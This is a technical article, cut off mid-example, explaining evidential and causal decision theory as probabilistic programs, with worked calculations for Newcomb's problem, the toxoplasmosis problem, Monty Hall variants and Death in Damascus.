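# Evidential and causal decision theory as probabilistic programs and in sequential environments

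## The two theories, causal graphs and probabilistic programs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when it is uncertain of their outcomes. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. But "its probability given the act" can be read in two ways. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent conditions on the act, treating it as evidence about the world like any other fact. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent treats the act as if someone had set it from outside, and leaves its beliefs about the causes of the act unchanged.

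For most decisions the two readings agree. Studying makes a student more likely to pass, and the news that she has studied is also evidence that she will pass. The readings differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, such an act can be auspicious without being efficacious.

Both theories become computable once someone writes the world, including the agent, as a probabilistic program. Such a program contains random choices and observation statements, and it defines a probability distribution over its results. Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses by conditioning the program on an act, while under causal decision theory it chooses by intervening on the act.

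### Two test problems

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

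| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there, while taking both is strong evidence that it is not. Since the million is so much larger than the $1,000, the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance for EDT to recommend one box. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and the agent can no longer change the contents. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

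Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would be better. She would signal "both" whatever she saw, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal, or without having such a friend at all. One-boxers answer that nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying the ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On their view, the one-boxers did better because they had better options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can still grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand.

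Professionals still disagree. In a 2020 poll of philosophers, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards one box (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*) and 39 percent were for two boxes (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). The split was much wider among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, with 73 percent for two boxes and 21 percent for one.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018; first appeared in 2015) uses the toxoplasmosis problem to balance Newcomb's problem, which on its own can make EDT look like the theory that earns more. In the problem's imaginary world, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and gives them unpleasant symptoms. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it feels nice, but infected people are more likely to pet kittens. EDT recommends not petting the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection.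 CDT recommends petting it, because petting does not cause infection and the agent enjoys it whether or not it is infected.

Philosophers call an older version the smoking lesion problem. In it, a hidden condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Everitt and his co-authors dropped that version because readers now know that smoking does cause lung cancer and have to keep setting that fact aside.

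Defenders of EDT have a standard answer to such cases, the "tickle defense", which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. An agent with the parasite would presumably notice an urge to pet the kitten. Once the agent has taken that feeling into account, petting the kitten adds no further evidence of infection, so EDT also recommends petting. The defense works only for agents who know their own motives and know that they act on them, and critics including David Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also cover agents who do not. Anyone formalizing the story must therefore decide whether the agent observes its own fondness for cats before it chooses. In Everitt and colleagues' version it does not, so petting is still evidence of infection.

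Everitt and colleagues themselves count one-boxing and petting as the winning choices. Neither theory delivers both.

### Why Savage's framework is not enough

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility a form that many textbooks still use. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the modeler supplies for each act a a probability distribution Pₐ over outcomes e, and the agent picks the act that maximizes

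Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e),

where u(e) is the utility of the outcome. For a program that plays chess there is little doubt about what Pₐ should be. In Newcomb's problem there is a great deal. The probability that a one-boxer finds the million could be the predictor's reliability, or it could be whatever credence the agent had, before considering any act, that the box was full. The story supports both numbers and Savage's formula contains no rule for choosing between them. Someone has to supply the act-dependent probabilities first, and by then that person has already sided with EDT or CDT.

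The same gap appears when the modeler starts from a table of acts and states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if she will pass and also if she will fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to use states ("will pass", "will fail") that are not independent of her acts. Any adequate table needs independent states. Requiring probabilistic independence gives EDT, while requiring causal independence gives CDT.

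Everitt and colleagues connect the difficulty to an assumption about whether the agent is part of its environment. In a *dualistic* model, the agent is outside the environment, which receives the agent's acts as inputs and has no other information about it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, as dualistic in this sense, and report the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. In a *physicalistic* model, the environment contains the agent and can hold information about it, such as a forecast of its choice, a parasite in its body, or a copy of its source code. An act then both changes the world and provides evidence about it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures may be a means of procrastination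 and also evidence that the air in the room is bad.

Their own formalism is incomplete because a causal graph has no arrow for a logical connection. For example, if an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, against an opponent running identical code, the two choices must match as a matter of logic.

### One graph, two formulas

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point at it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues use three variables: the hidden state s, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both its act and the outcome; the act a; and the percept e, their term for the outcome that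 the environment returns. The graph has arrows from s to a, from s to e and from a to e, so that

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

In the toxoplasmosis problem, P(s) is the probability of infection, P(a | s) is the probability that an infected or a healthy agent pets the kitten, and P(e | s, a) is the probability that the agent feels a certain way afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. The arrow from s to the agent's choice can be read as shorthand for a common cause, the agent's earlier state of mind, which influences both the forecast and the choice, rather than as a direct influence of the sealed box on the choice. This simplification is acceptable here because the act has no influence on the content with or without it.

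EDT picks the act that maximizes Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), with

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a).

CDT picks the act that maximizes Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), with

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s).

The formulas differ in one term. An evidential agent weighs each hidden state by P(s | a), its probability given the act under consideration, and a causal agent weighs it by P(s), its probability before any act. By Bayes' rule,

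P(s | a) = P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a),

so the two weights differ by the factor P(a | s) / P(a). If the act is equally likely in every hidden state, this factor is 1 and the theories agree. Evidential reasoning also needs P(a) to be above zero, which means that the model must assign a probability to the agent's own act. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected this requirement, arguing that an agent cannot predict its choice while still deliberating about it. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replied that deliberators may sensibly hold such probabilities, though CDT can do without them. The CDT formula above indeed makes no use of P(a | s).

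The symbol do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. To intervene on a variable, delete that variable's own factor from the product and put the chosen value wherever the variable appears as a parent. Here the deletion removes P(a | s) and leaves

P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a),

and summing over s gives the CDT formula. In the picture, the arrow from s to a disappears while the arrow from a to e stays. Conditioning deletes nothing. It keeps all three factors, discards every case in which the agent does something else, and rescales what remains.

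The do-operator is defined only relative to a graph, and the probabilities alone do not determine which graph to use. Suppose a modeler of the toxoplasmosis problem reversed the arrow from infection to petting and wrote the same joint distribution as P(a) · P(s | a) · P(e | s, a). Intervening on the act would now delete P(a) and leave P(s | a) in place, so CDT would recommend not petting the kitten, as EDT does. This graph represents a world in which petting kittens gives people the parasite. The correlations are consistent with both graphs, so the modeler has to know how infection works to choose between them.

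Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour drew a more radical conclusion from the interventionist picture. On their view, which Schwarz discusses, everyone should compute expected utility with conditional probabilities, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about whether an act counts as an intervention. Their disagreement would then be about facts about agents rather than the norms of rational choice.

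The formulas are older than the graph. Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker proposed a causal alternative that replaces the conditional probability of a state with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published and developed the idea in 1978, distinguishing an act's value as news from its usefulness in attaining goals. In the early 1980s, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis avoided such conditionals by averaging over the factors outside the agent's influence, weighted by their unconditional probabilities. If s stands for those factors, Skyrms's formula is the CDT formula above. The causal variants agree on ordinary cases, including Newcomb's problem.

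### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two extra kinds of statement. A *sample* statement draws a value at random from a distribution, and an *observe* statement conditions the program on a fact. Most programming languages can already draw random numbers. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes that they lack a way to write conditioning into the program and a procedure that carries it out.

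*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) gives a three-line example. A game-show host has hidden a car behind one of three doors, and the player has picked the middle one. The host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens the left door, which has no car behind it. The question is where the car is.

```
car = sample(uniform(left, middle, right))
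observe(car != left)
return car
```

After the first line each door has probability 1/3. The second line removes the runs with the car on the left, leaving probability 1/3 each for the middle and right doors. These add up to 2/3, so at this stage the program describes a *subdistribution*, an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than 1. The missing probability is that of the runs that contradict an observation. Dividing by 2/3 restores the total to 1 and gives each remaining door probability 1/2, so the player gains nothing by switching.

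In the Monty Hall problem, the host opens the left door on purpose, knowing where the car is and avoiding both the car and the player's door. The program needs another sample statement for the host's choice, which depends on where the car is, and the observation is that the host chose the left door. The subdistribution becomes 1/6 for the middle door and 1/3 for the right, which rescales to 1/3 and 2/3, so the player should switch. The player sees an open left door and no car in both stories, but the answers differ because different processes opened the door, and a program has to specify the process.

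Any causal graph translates into such a program. List the variables so that parents come before children, and write one sample statement for each:

```
s = sample(P(s))
a = sample(P(a | s))
e = sample(P(e | s, a))
return e
```

This is a straight-line program, in which each statement runs once, in order, with no loops. Its three sample statements are the three factors of P(s, a, e), and the variables on a statement's right-hand side are the parents in the graph. Di Lavore and colleagues show that, in their language, programs without observe statements correspond one-to-one with network diagrams, if one ignores the order of statements that do not depend on each other. Deleting a factor therefore corresponds to removing its statement from the code. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) explains that in ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic programs,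 an intervention removes a line from the program and with it the matching arrow from the network. To intervene in the kitten example, the modeler replaces the second line with `a = pet`. To condition instead, the modeler keeps that line and adds `observe(a == pet)` after it.

The translation back from programs to graphs is less general. Böck and Cito (2025), in *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops*, note that a program without loops or recursion compiles to a graph with one variable per sample statement. A loop can execute the same sample statement any number of times, so a short program may define an unlimited number of random variables, and no finite graph can have one node for each of them. Programs can therefore express everything that the three-variable graph does, as well as decision problems that no finite graph of this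 kind can represent.

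## Writing a decision problem as a program

The notation of Di Lavore and colleagues has three kinds of statement. An arrow draws a value, so `host ← f(car)` runs a process `f` on the car's position and stores the result as `host`. `OBSERVE(x = y)` discards every run in which `x` and `y` differ. `RETURN` names the variables whose distribution the reader wants. The notation is a simplified version of one used in Haskell. It has no loops, and its programs are short enough to evaluate with pen and paper.

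### Evaluating a program by hand

The reader keeps a running list of the possible values of all variables so far, each with its probability. This list is a subdistribution. An arrow splits each entry into one entry for every value that the process can produce, multiplying the probabilities. An observation strikes out the entries that contradict it. `RETURN` drops the other variables and adds up any entries that have become identical. The Monty Hall problem, in which the player has picked the middle door and the host knowingly opens the left one, looks like this, with the running list on the right:

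```
1  car  ← UNIFORM{L, M, R}     1/3 (L)    1/3 (M)    1/3 (R)
2  host ← CASE car OF          1/3 (L,R)  1/6 (M,L)  1/6 (M,R)  1/3 (R,L)
            L ↦ R
            M ↦ 1/2 L + 1/2 R
            R ↦ L
3  OBSERVE(host = L)           1/6 (M,L)  1/3 (R,L)
4  OBSERVE(car ≠ L)            1/6 (M,L)  1/3 (R,L)
5  RETURN(car)                 1/6 (M)    1/3 (R)
```

The host has a choice only when the car is behind the middle door, so that case splits in two. The final entries add up to 1/2, the probability of everything the player observed, which Di Lavore and colleagues call the *validity* of the program. Dividing each entry by this total gives 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the right. Line 4, which the original program omits, removes nothing here because this host never reveals the car.

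In "Monty Fall", Jeffrey Rosenthal's name for the version with the banana peel, the host falls against one of the other two doors at random. Replacing line 2 with `host ← UNIFORM{L, R}` models this. All six combinations now start at 1/6. Line 3 keeps the three with an open left door, and line 4 removes the one with the car behind it, leaving 1/6 for each of the other two doors. Changing this one line lowers the chance that the car is on the right from 2/3 to 1/2. The earlier three-line program takes the fall against the left door as given. Its validity is 2/3 instead of 1/3, but it gives the same answer.

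Writing stories as programs also shows when two of them are the same problem. In the Three Prisoners problem, a governor has pardoned one of three prisoners at random. Prisoner A asks the warden to name one of the other two who will die, and the warden truthfully answers "B". If we rename A as the middle door, B as the left door and C as the right door, we get the Monty Hall program. A's chance of a pardon is still 1/3, and C's has risen to 2/3.

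Di Lavore and colleagues prove that rescaling at the end gives the same answer as rescaling after every line. But it is a mistake to rescale a later part of the program separately for each of its inputs. For example, lines 2 to 5 of the Monty Hall program can be treated as a single process that receives the car's position. Its runs survive with probability 1/2 if the car is in the middle, 1 if it is on the right, and 0 if it is on the left. Rescaling each surviving case to 1 before combining them would give 1/2 for both the middle and right doors, which is the Monty Fall answer. It would discard the player's only evidence, which is that this host was twice as likely to open the left door if the car was on the right as if it was in the middle.

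### What the language proves about itself

A few rules determine which changes preserve a program's meaning. Two adjacent statements can switch places if neither uses the other's result. `OBSERVE(x = y)` is equivalent to `OBSERVE(y = x)`, and after such an observation, y can replace x in the rest of the program. `OBSERVE(x = x)` can be deleted.

Di Lavore and colleagues prove that the language with these rules is sound and complete for *copy-discard-compare categories*. Such a category is a system of processes that can run in sequence or in parallel, and that can copy, discard and compare values. Comparing two values returns their common value if they agree and fails if they don't. Random processes with subdistributions as their results form one such system. Soundness means that if the rules turn one program into another, the two have the same meaning in every system of this kind. Completeness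 means that if two programs have the same meaning in all these systems, however one interprets the names of their processes, the rules can turn one into the other.

The completeness result applies to the whole class of systems, not to subdistributions in particular. The language itself contains only names for processes and the types of their inputs and outputs, while the `CASE` tables above belong to the interpretation. The rules therefore cannot prove that turning over a fair coin leaves it fair, since this depends on the number 1/2. Adding the laws for mixing probabilities could make the language complete for subdistributions, but according to Di Lavore and colleagues, doing so would exclude many other systems, including those with continuous probabilities.

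A modeler cannot use either theorem to check whether a program fits a story. The paper's broader message is that "proper formalisation dispels confusion", and *Partial Markov Categories* (2025), which describes the framework that inspired the language, likewise recommends its notation for making modeling assumptions explicit. Making them explicit is nearly enough to settle the Monty Hall problem, because the story specifies how the host behaves. Newcomb's story specifies that prediction and choice usually match but not why, so at least three different programs fit it.

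### Newcomb's problem with a common cause

Everitt and colleagues draw a hidden state first and let the act depend on it. In arrow notation, with the error rate of 0.01 that they use when they extend the problem to two steps, their model becomes:

```
box    ← UNIFORM{full, empty}
choice ← CASE box OF
           full  ↦ 0.99 one + 0.01 both
           empty ↦ 0.01 one + 0.99 both
payoff ← CASE (box, choice) OF
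           (full, one)   ↦ $1,000,000
           (full, both)  ↦ $1,001,000
           (empty, one)  ↦ $0
           (empty, both) ↦ $1,000
RETURN(choice, payoff)
```

The resulting probabilities are 0.495 for one-boxing with the million, 0.495 for two-boxing with $1,000, and 0.005 for each of the two mispredicted cases. They add up to 1 because nothing has been observed. Everitt and colleagues require a nonzero error rate so that every act has some probability in every hidden state. In this program, each act would have an overall probability of 1/2 even without errors. The requirement matters once the agent can look into the box before choosing, because a model without errors could not then assign a value to defying the prediction.

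Since the step from box to choice is only shorthand for an earlier common cause, a fuller program would name that cause. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes one that a predictor could exploit with present-day statistics. The predictor sorts people into groups by traits such as education or brain volume, having learned how often each group takes one box. One of Neal's numerical examples translates into this program:

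```
group      ← 0.8 G1 + 0.2 G2
prediction ← CASE group OF
               G1 ↦ 0.139 one + 0.861 both
               G2 ↦ one
choice     ← CASE group OF
               G1 ↦ 0.05 one + 0.95 both
               G2 ↦ 0.55 one + 0.45 both
```

If the predictor always forecast the majority choice of each group, it would correctly predict about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. By sometimes predicting one-boxing in the first group, it brings both figures to 77 percent. To learn how each group tends to choose, it has to deceive people. It tells a sample from each group that they are facing a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of a certain accuracy, then observes their choices. If it could not have achieved the accuracy it announced, it tries again with a lower figure. Neal considers this expensive and unethical but feasible.

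There is a little evidence that such patterns exist. In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to dozens of earlier questions. The program did not exist. Of the 40 people, 65 percent took one box. Afterward, the experimenters found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have been right for about 70 percent of the one-boxers and about 70 percent of the two-boxers. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

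A modeler who writes a common-cause program assumes that something in the past shaped both the prediction and the choice. This assumption fixes the causal direction and matches how employers, spouses and statisticians predict people. The modeler must also decide what the agent knows about the cause. Adding `OBSERVE(group = G2)` to Neal's program makes the prediction certain to be "one", whatever the agent does. Neal therefore counts the situation as a Newcomb problem only if the agent cannot work out the prediction from what it knows about itself.

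### Newcomb's problem as a constraint

Di Lavore and colleagues manage without any story about causes. They put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one, draw prediction and choice independently, and then observe that the two agree:

```
prediction ← UNIFORM{one, both}
choice     ← UNIFORM{one, both}
OBSERVE(prediction = choice)
payoff     ← CASE (prediction, choice) OF
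               (one, one)   ↦ $10
               (one, both)  ↦ $11
               (both, one)  ↦ $0
               (both, both) ↦ $1
RETURN(choice, payoff)
```

The first two lines give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The observation strikes out both mismatches, leaving 1/4 for one-boxing with $10 and 1/4 for two-boxing with $1. For a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, the authors replace the observation with a softer one:

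```
correctness ← CASE (prediction, choice) OF
                equal   ↦ 4/5 true + 1/5 false
                unequal ↦ 1/5 true + 4/5 false
OBSERVE(correctness = true)
```

The program now keeps a mismatch with probability 1/5 and a match with probability 4/5. After rescaling, each matching pair has probability 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1.

This approach goes back to *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023), which builds every decision problem from three parts. An environment produces a situation, an agent sees some of it and picks an act, and a final process checks that the situation and the act are compatible and computes the utility. Di Lavore and Román needed the third part because no process can fail in the usual algebra of random processes, so that algebra cannot require a prediction to match an act after both have been made.

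The constraint program doesn't specify a causal direction, because the language allows its first two lines to be swapped and the observation that the choice and the prediction match is symmetric. The program is consistent with a common cause of both, with the prediction influencing the choice, and even with the choice affecting the past. This isn't a problem for EDT, which uses only the probabilities. Applying CDT requires deciding whether the match would still hold after an intervention on the choice, and Di Lavore and Román leave interventions to later work.

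The probabilities cannot determine the direction of the arrow, just as they could not for infection and petting. If we set the error rate in Everitt and colleagues' program to 0.2 and treat a full box as a prediction of one-boxing, the probabilities are again 0.4 for each match and 0.1 for each mismatch.

The constraint has the advantage of translating the sentence "the predictor is usually right" directly, without adding anything to it. But its 80 percent is the predictor's accuracy only because the first line makes the two predictions equally likely. If the modeler thinks that the predictor forecasts one-boxing nine times out of ten and changes the first line accordingly, the same soft observation makes the prediction right for 97 percent of one-boxers and only 31 percent of two-boxers. The first common-cause program has a similar weakness. Its 0.99 is the probability of the choice given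 the contents of the box, whereas Newcomb's story gives the probability of a correct prediction for each choice.

### Newcomb's problem as a simulation

The predictor may also get its forecast by running the agent's own decision procedure. Everitt and colleagues mention that a predictor could have access to an AI's source code, and the philosopher David Lewis, whom Neal quotes, called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence". A program for this case calls the same procedure twice:

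```
code       ← UNIFORM{c1, c2}
prediction ← AGENT(code)
box        ← FILL(prediction)
choice     ← AGENT(code)
payoff     ← PAY(box, choice)
RETURN(choice, payoff)
```

`AGENT` returns "one" for c1 and "both" for c2, `FILL` puts the million in the box if the prediction is "one", and `PAY` is the usual payoff table. The prediction is always right, although no line specifies its accuracy. The first line represents the modeler's uncertainty about which code the agent runs.

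This works only if the procedure is deterministic, so that both calls return the same result when they run the same code on the same input. If `AGENT` tossed a fair coin on each call, the two calls would agree half the time, and the choice would carry no information about the prediction. Di Lavore and Román make the general point about random processes that two copies of one coin toss always agree, but a second toss may come out differently. To model a randomizing agent, the modeler has to draw the random numbers beforehand and pass the same ones to both calls. The predictor calls the procedure first, but the order could be reversed because neither call uses the other's result.

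The simulation program is therefore also a common-cause program, in which the agent's code causes both the prediction and the choice. The three-variable graph allows intervention only on the act, but the program allows it in two places. Replacing only the second call changes the choice but not the prediction, while replacing the procedure itself changes both.

Neal argues that only simulation could make predictions with an accuracy like 99.99 percent. Statistics on groups would miss the person who changes their mind because an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks. Simulating a human being this accurately is far beyond current technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. But it would be easy to simulate a program that deliberates in an artificial environment, by copying it and running the copy on a faster computer to get the answer.

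The program above omits the agent's uncertainty about whether it is real or simulated. If a detailed simulation has the same thoughts as the real agent, a deliberating agent cannot tell which of the two calls it is. Neal gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Since the simulated agent's choice causally determines what goes into the box, he concludes that even CDT recommends one-boxing here, provided that the simulated agent cares how much the real one gets. When the prediction comes from group statistics instead, he argues for taking both boxes.

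### The toxoplasmosis problem

The kitten story leaves less room for choice, because it names the common cause. Everitt and colleagues give the parasite a probability of one half. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and the illness costs 10:

```
parasite ← UNIFORM{infected, healthy}
act      ← CASE parasite OF
             infected ↦ 0.8 pet + 0.2 not
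             healthy  ↦ 0.2 pet + 0.8 not
utility  ← CASE (parasite, act) OF
             (infected, pet) ↦ -9
             (infected, not) ↦ -10
             (healthy, pet)  ↦ 1
             (healthy, not)  ↦ 0
RETURN(act, utility)
```

Modeling the tickle defense takes two more lines. The program draws an `urge` that depends on the parasite, makes the act depend only on the urge (with some chance of going against it), and observes the urge before the agent acts. In their model of the smoking lesion problem, Di Lavore and Román also draw the desire to smoke as a separate variable, together with the gene, but they do not let the agent observe the desire. They point out that the usual argument for not smoking relies on an unstated correlation between having the desire and acting on it.

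Without those extra lines, the kitten program has the same form as the first common-cause program for Newcomb's problem. Being healthy corresponds to a full box, leaving the kitten alone to taking one box, and the pleasure of petting to the money in the transparent box. The match is exact for the version with the $1 and $10 boxes and a predictor that is 80 percent accurate. Adding 10 to every utility in the kitten problem, which doesn't affect the choice, turns -9, -10, 1 and 0 into the dollar payoffs 1, 0, 11 and 10, with the same respective probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.

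A rule that uses only these probabilities and payoffs must therefore treat the two problems alike. Everitt and colleagues, who count both one-boxing and petting as winning, would need a rule that also depends on the source of the correlation. Such a rule could use the fact, shown in the simulation program, that the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure and the parasite does not.

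## Computing the evidential choice by conditioning

To find the evidential value of an act a, the modeler adds the line `OBSERVE(choice = a)` to the program, which discards every run in which the agent does something else. The modeler then rescales the probabilities of the remaining runs to sum to 1 and computes the expected utility. The modeler repeats this for every other act, starting from the original program each time. EDT recommends the act with the highest value.

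### Newcomb's problem and the kitten

In the first common-cause program for Newcomb's problem, with an error rate of 0.01, the calculation looks like this:

| | `OBSERVE(choice = one)` | `OBSERVE(choice = both)` |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining runs | 0.495 ($1,000,000), 0.005 ($0) | 0.495 ($1,000), 0.005 ($1,001,000) |
| Validity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After rescaling | 0.99 ($1,000,000), 0.01 ($0) | 0.99 ($1,000), 0.01 ($1,001,000) |
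| Expected payoff | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Leike and Everitt, who published Python code for the examples in their paper with Hutter, get the same two figures. If the predictor's error rate is ε, one-boxing has an expected payoff of (1 − ε) · $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000 + ε · $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when ε is below 0.4995, so the predictor only needs to be right about 50.1 percent of the time.

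Both acts have probability 1/2 in this program, so rescaling doubles both columns and cannot change the ranking. It can change the ranking when the acts have different probabilities, as in Neal's example with two groups of people, where only 15 percent take one box. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is worth about $770,000 after rescaling and two-boxing about $231,000. Without rescaling, the totals would be about $116,000 and $196,000, and two-boxing would look better only because more people do it.

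Evidential values are comparatively easy to estimate from data. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that this requires no experiment. One can observe similar agents facing the same problem, record what they saw, did and received, and average the results for each act.

The method also works for programs that already contain an observation, such as the one in which Di Lavore and colleagues require the prediction and the choice to match. With their boxes of $1 and $10 and a perfect predictor, one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing $1. With a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, the values are

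one box: 0.8 · $10 + 0.2 · $0 = $8,
both boxes: 0.8 · $1 + 0.2 · $11 = $3.

(One sentence in the paper attaches the letter for one-boxing to the $3, but the calculation itself is correct.)

In the toxoplasmosis problem, conditioning on petting raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.8, and conditioning on not petting lowers it to 0.2. The values are therefore

petting: 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7,
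not petting: 0.2 · (−10) + 0.8 · 0 = −2,

and EDT leaves the kitten alone.

In each of these problems, the agent can take a small sure gain, and there is a large stake that its act does not influence. EDT gives up the gain if the stake, multiplied by the difference between the two acts in the probability of a good outcome, is larger. For the kitten, the stake is 10 and the gain is 1, so EDT refuses to pet it if infection is more than 10 percentage points likelier given petting than given not petting. In the program, the difference is 60 points. The threshold is only 0.1 points in Newcomb's problem with the original payoffs. It is also 0.1 points in the smoking lesion problem as Di Lavore and Román set it up, where smoking has a utility of 1 and dying of cancer has a utility of -1,000, so even a very weak correlation between smoking and cancer makes EDT refrain.

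### The general statement

Di Lavore and Román define the procedure for any decision problem with their three parts. The environment w produces a pair (c, o), the agent sees only o and performs act x with probability a(x | o), and the final process f turns c and x into a utility u or rejects them. For finite tables of probabilities, the evidential value of x is

V(x) = Σ u · w(c, o) · a(x | o) · f(u | c, x) / Σ w(c, o) · a(x | o) · f(u | c, x),

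where both sums run over all c, o and u. The denominator is the probability that the agent performs x and the constraint holds. If f never rejects anything, the denominator is simply the probability of x, and the formula is the ordinary EDT formula with c as the hidden state.

Di Lavore and Román express this definition in category theory so that it does not depend on finite tables. In a *Markov category*, as they use the term, every random process returns a result, and any process with two outputs splits into a process for one output and a conditional process that produces the other. A *partial Markov category* keeps the splitting but allows processes to fail. Expressing observations also requires a *comparator*, the comparison operation of copy-discard-compare categories. Comparing the agent's act with a fixed x corresponds to `OBSERVE(choice = x)`, and the rescaling that follows is called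 *normalization*.

In this setting they prove a "synthetic" Bayes' theorem, derived from the axioms instead of from arithmetic with probabilities. It connects two ways of learning about a hidden state from an act. The first is to run the program forward and discard the runs with a different act. In the kitten program, observing that the agent pets the kitten leaves weights of 0.4 for infected and 0.1 for healthy. The second is to construct the reverse process, which takes an act and returns a distribution over hidden states. Given petting, it returns 0.8 for infected and 0.2 for healthy. By the theorem, the two results are equal up to a constant factor, here the probability of petting, 0.5. Rescaling removes this factor, so observing the act in a program gives the same answer as putting P(s | a) into the EDT formula. A causal decision theorist can accept the theorem without accepting EDT,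 because the theorem is only about how to calculate.

Judea Pearl and Richard Jeffrey proposed different rules for updating on uncertain evidence, and the two rules can lead to different beliefs. Di Lavore and Román prove that the rules give the same beliefs when the evidence is a definite value, so an agent that conditions on a definite act does not have to choose between them.

The comparator can't condition on an exact value of a continuous quantity. For example, the probability that a temperature is exactly 20 degrees is zero, so comparing it with 20 leaves no probability to rescale. Di Lavore and Román solve this by adding observations of fixed values as a separate construction and computing them from the conditional processes. The extended version of their paper, *Partial Markov Categories*, includes a Bayes' theorem for this construction but omits the section on decision theory.

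The agent can also condition on a strategy instead of a single act. Di Lavore and Román use the story "Death in Damascus", in which Death has promised to come for a merchant the next day. The merchant can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but Death predicts perfectly where he will be. Survival is worth 1,000, and fleeing subtracts 1. The merchant gets 0 conditional on staying and −1 conditional on fleeing. If he can choose by tossing a coin, and Death cannot foresee how it lands, he survives half the time. The value of this strategy is the average of the four possible payoffs, 499.5 (the paper prints 445.5), so EDT recommends tossing the coin.

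### Acts of probability zero

Because rescaling divides by the probability of the act, the evidential value of an act the program rules out is undefined. Suppose the agent in the simulation program knows that it is running c1, the code that takes one box. Once the modeler has added `OBSERVE(code = c1)`, the line `OBSERVE(choice = both)` discards every remaining run. The Python function by Leike and Everitt would stop with a division by zero. In *Partial Markov Categories*, a normalization still exists, but any distribution qualifies as one, so the formalism does not determine the value of two-boxing.

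This is awkward for a theory of choice, since an agent that is certain to take one box cannot compare that act with the alternative. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem with their nonzero error rate. The probabilities of acts in their model are beliefs and need not match what the agent does, so the agent can follow a deterministic policy while remaining uncertain about its own acts. Leike and Everitt defend this uncertainty by noting that an agent that knew its next act could decide to do something else, which would be a paradox.

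A small positive probability makes the calculation possible, but the result can then depend on how the modeler distributes that probability. Suppose that the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 and that the agent almost always takes one box but on rare occasions lapses and takes both. One-boxing is then worth about $990,000. If lapses are equally common with a full and an empty box, a lapse is no evidence about the contents, and two-boxing is worth $991,000. If lapses are 9,801 times as common with an empty box, a lapse means that the box is empty with probability 0.99, and two-boxing is worth only $11,000. Lapses can be arbitrarily rare in both models. EDT's recommendation depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, and an agent that has hardly ever lapsed will have little evidence about that ratio.

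### When the agent notices its own urge

To test the tickle defense, the modeler adds the urge to pet the kitten to the program as a variable:

```
parasite ← UNIFORM{infected, healthy}
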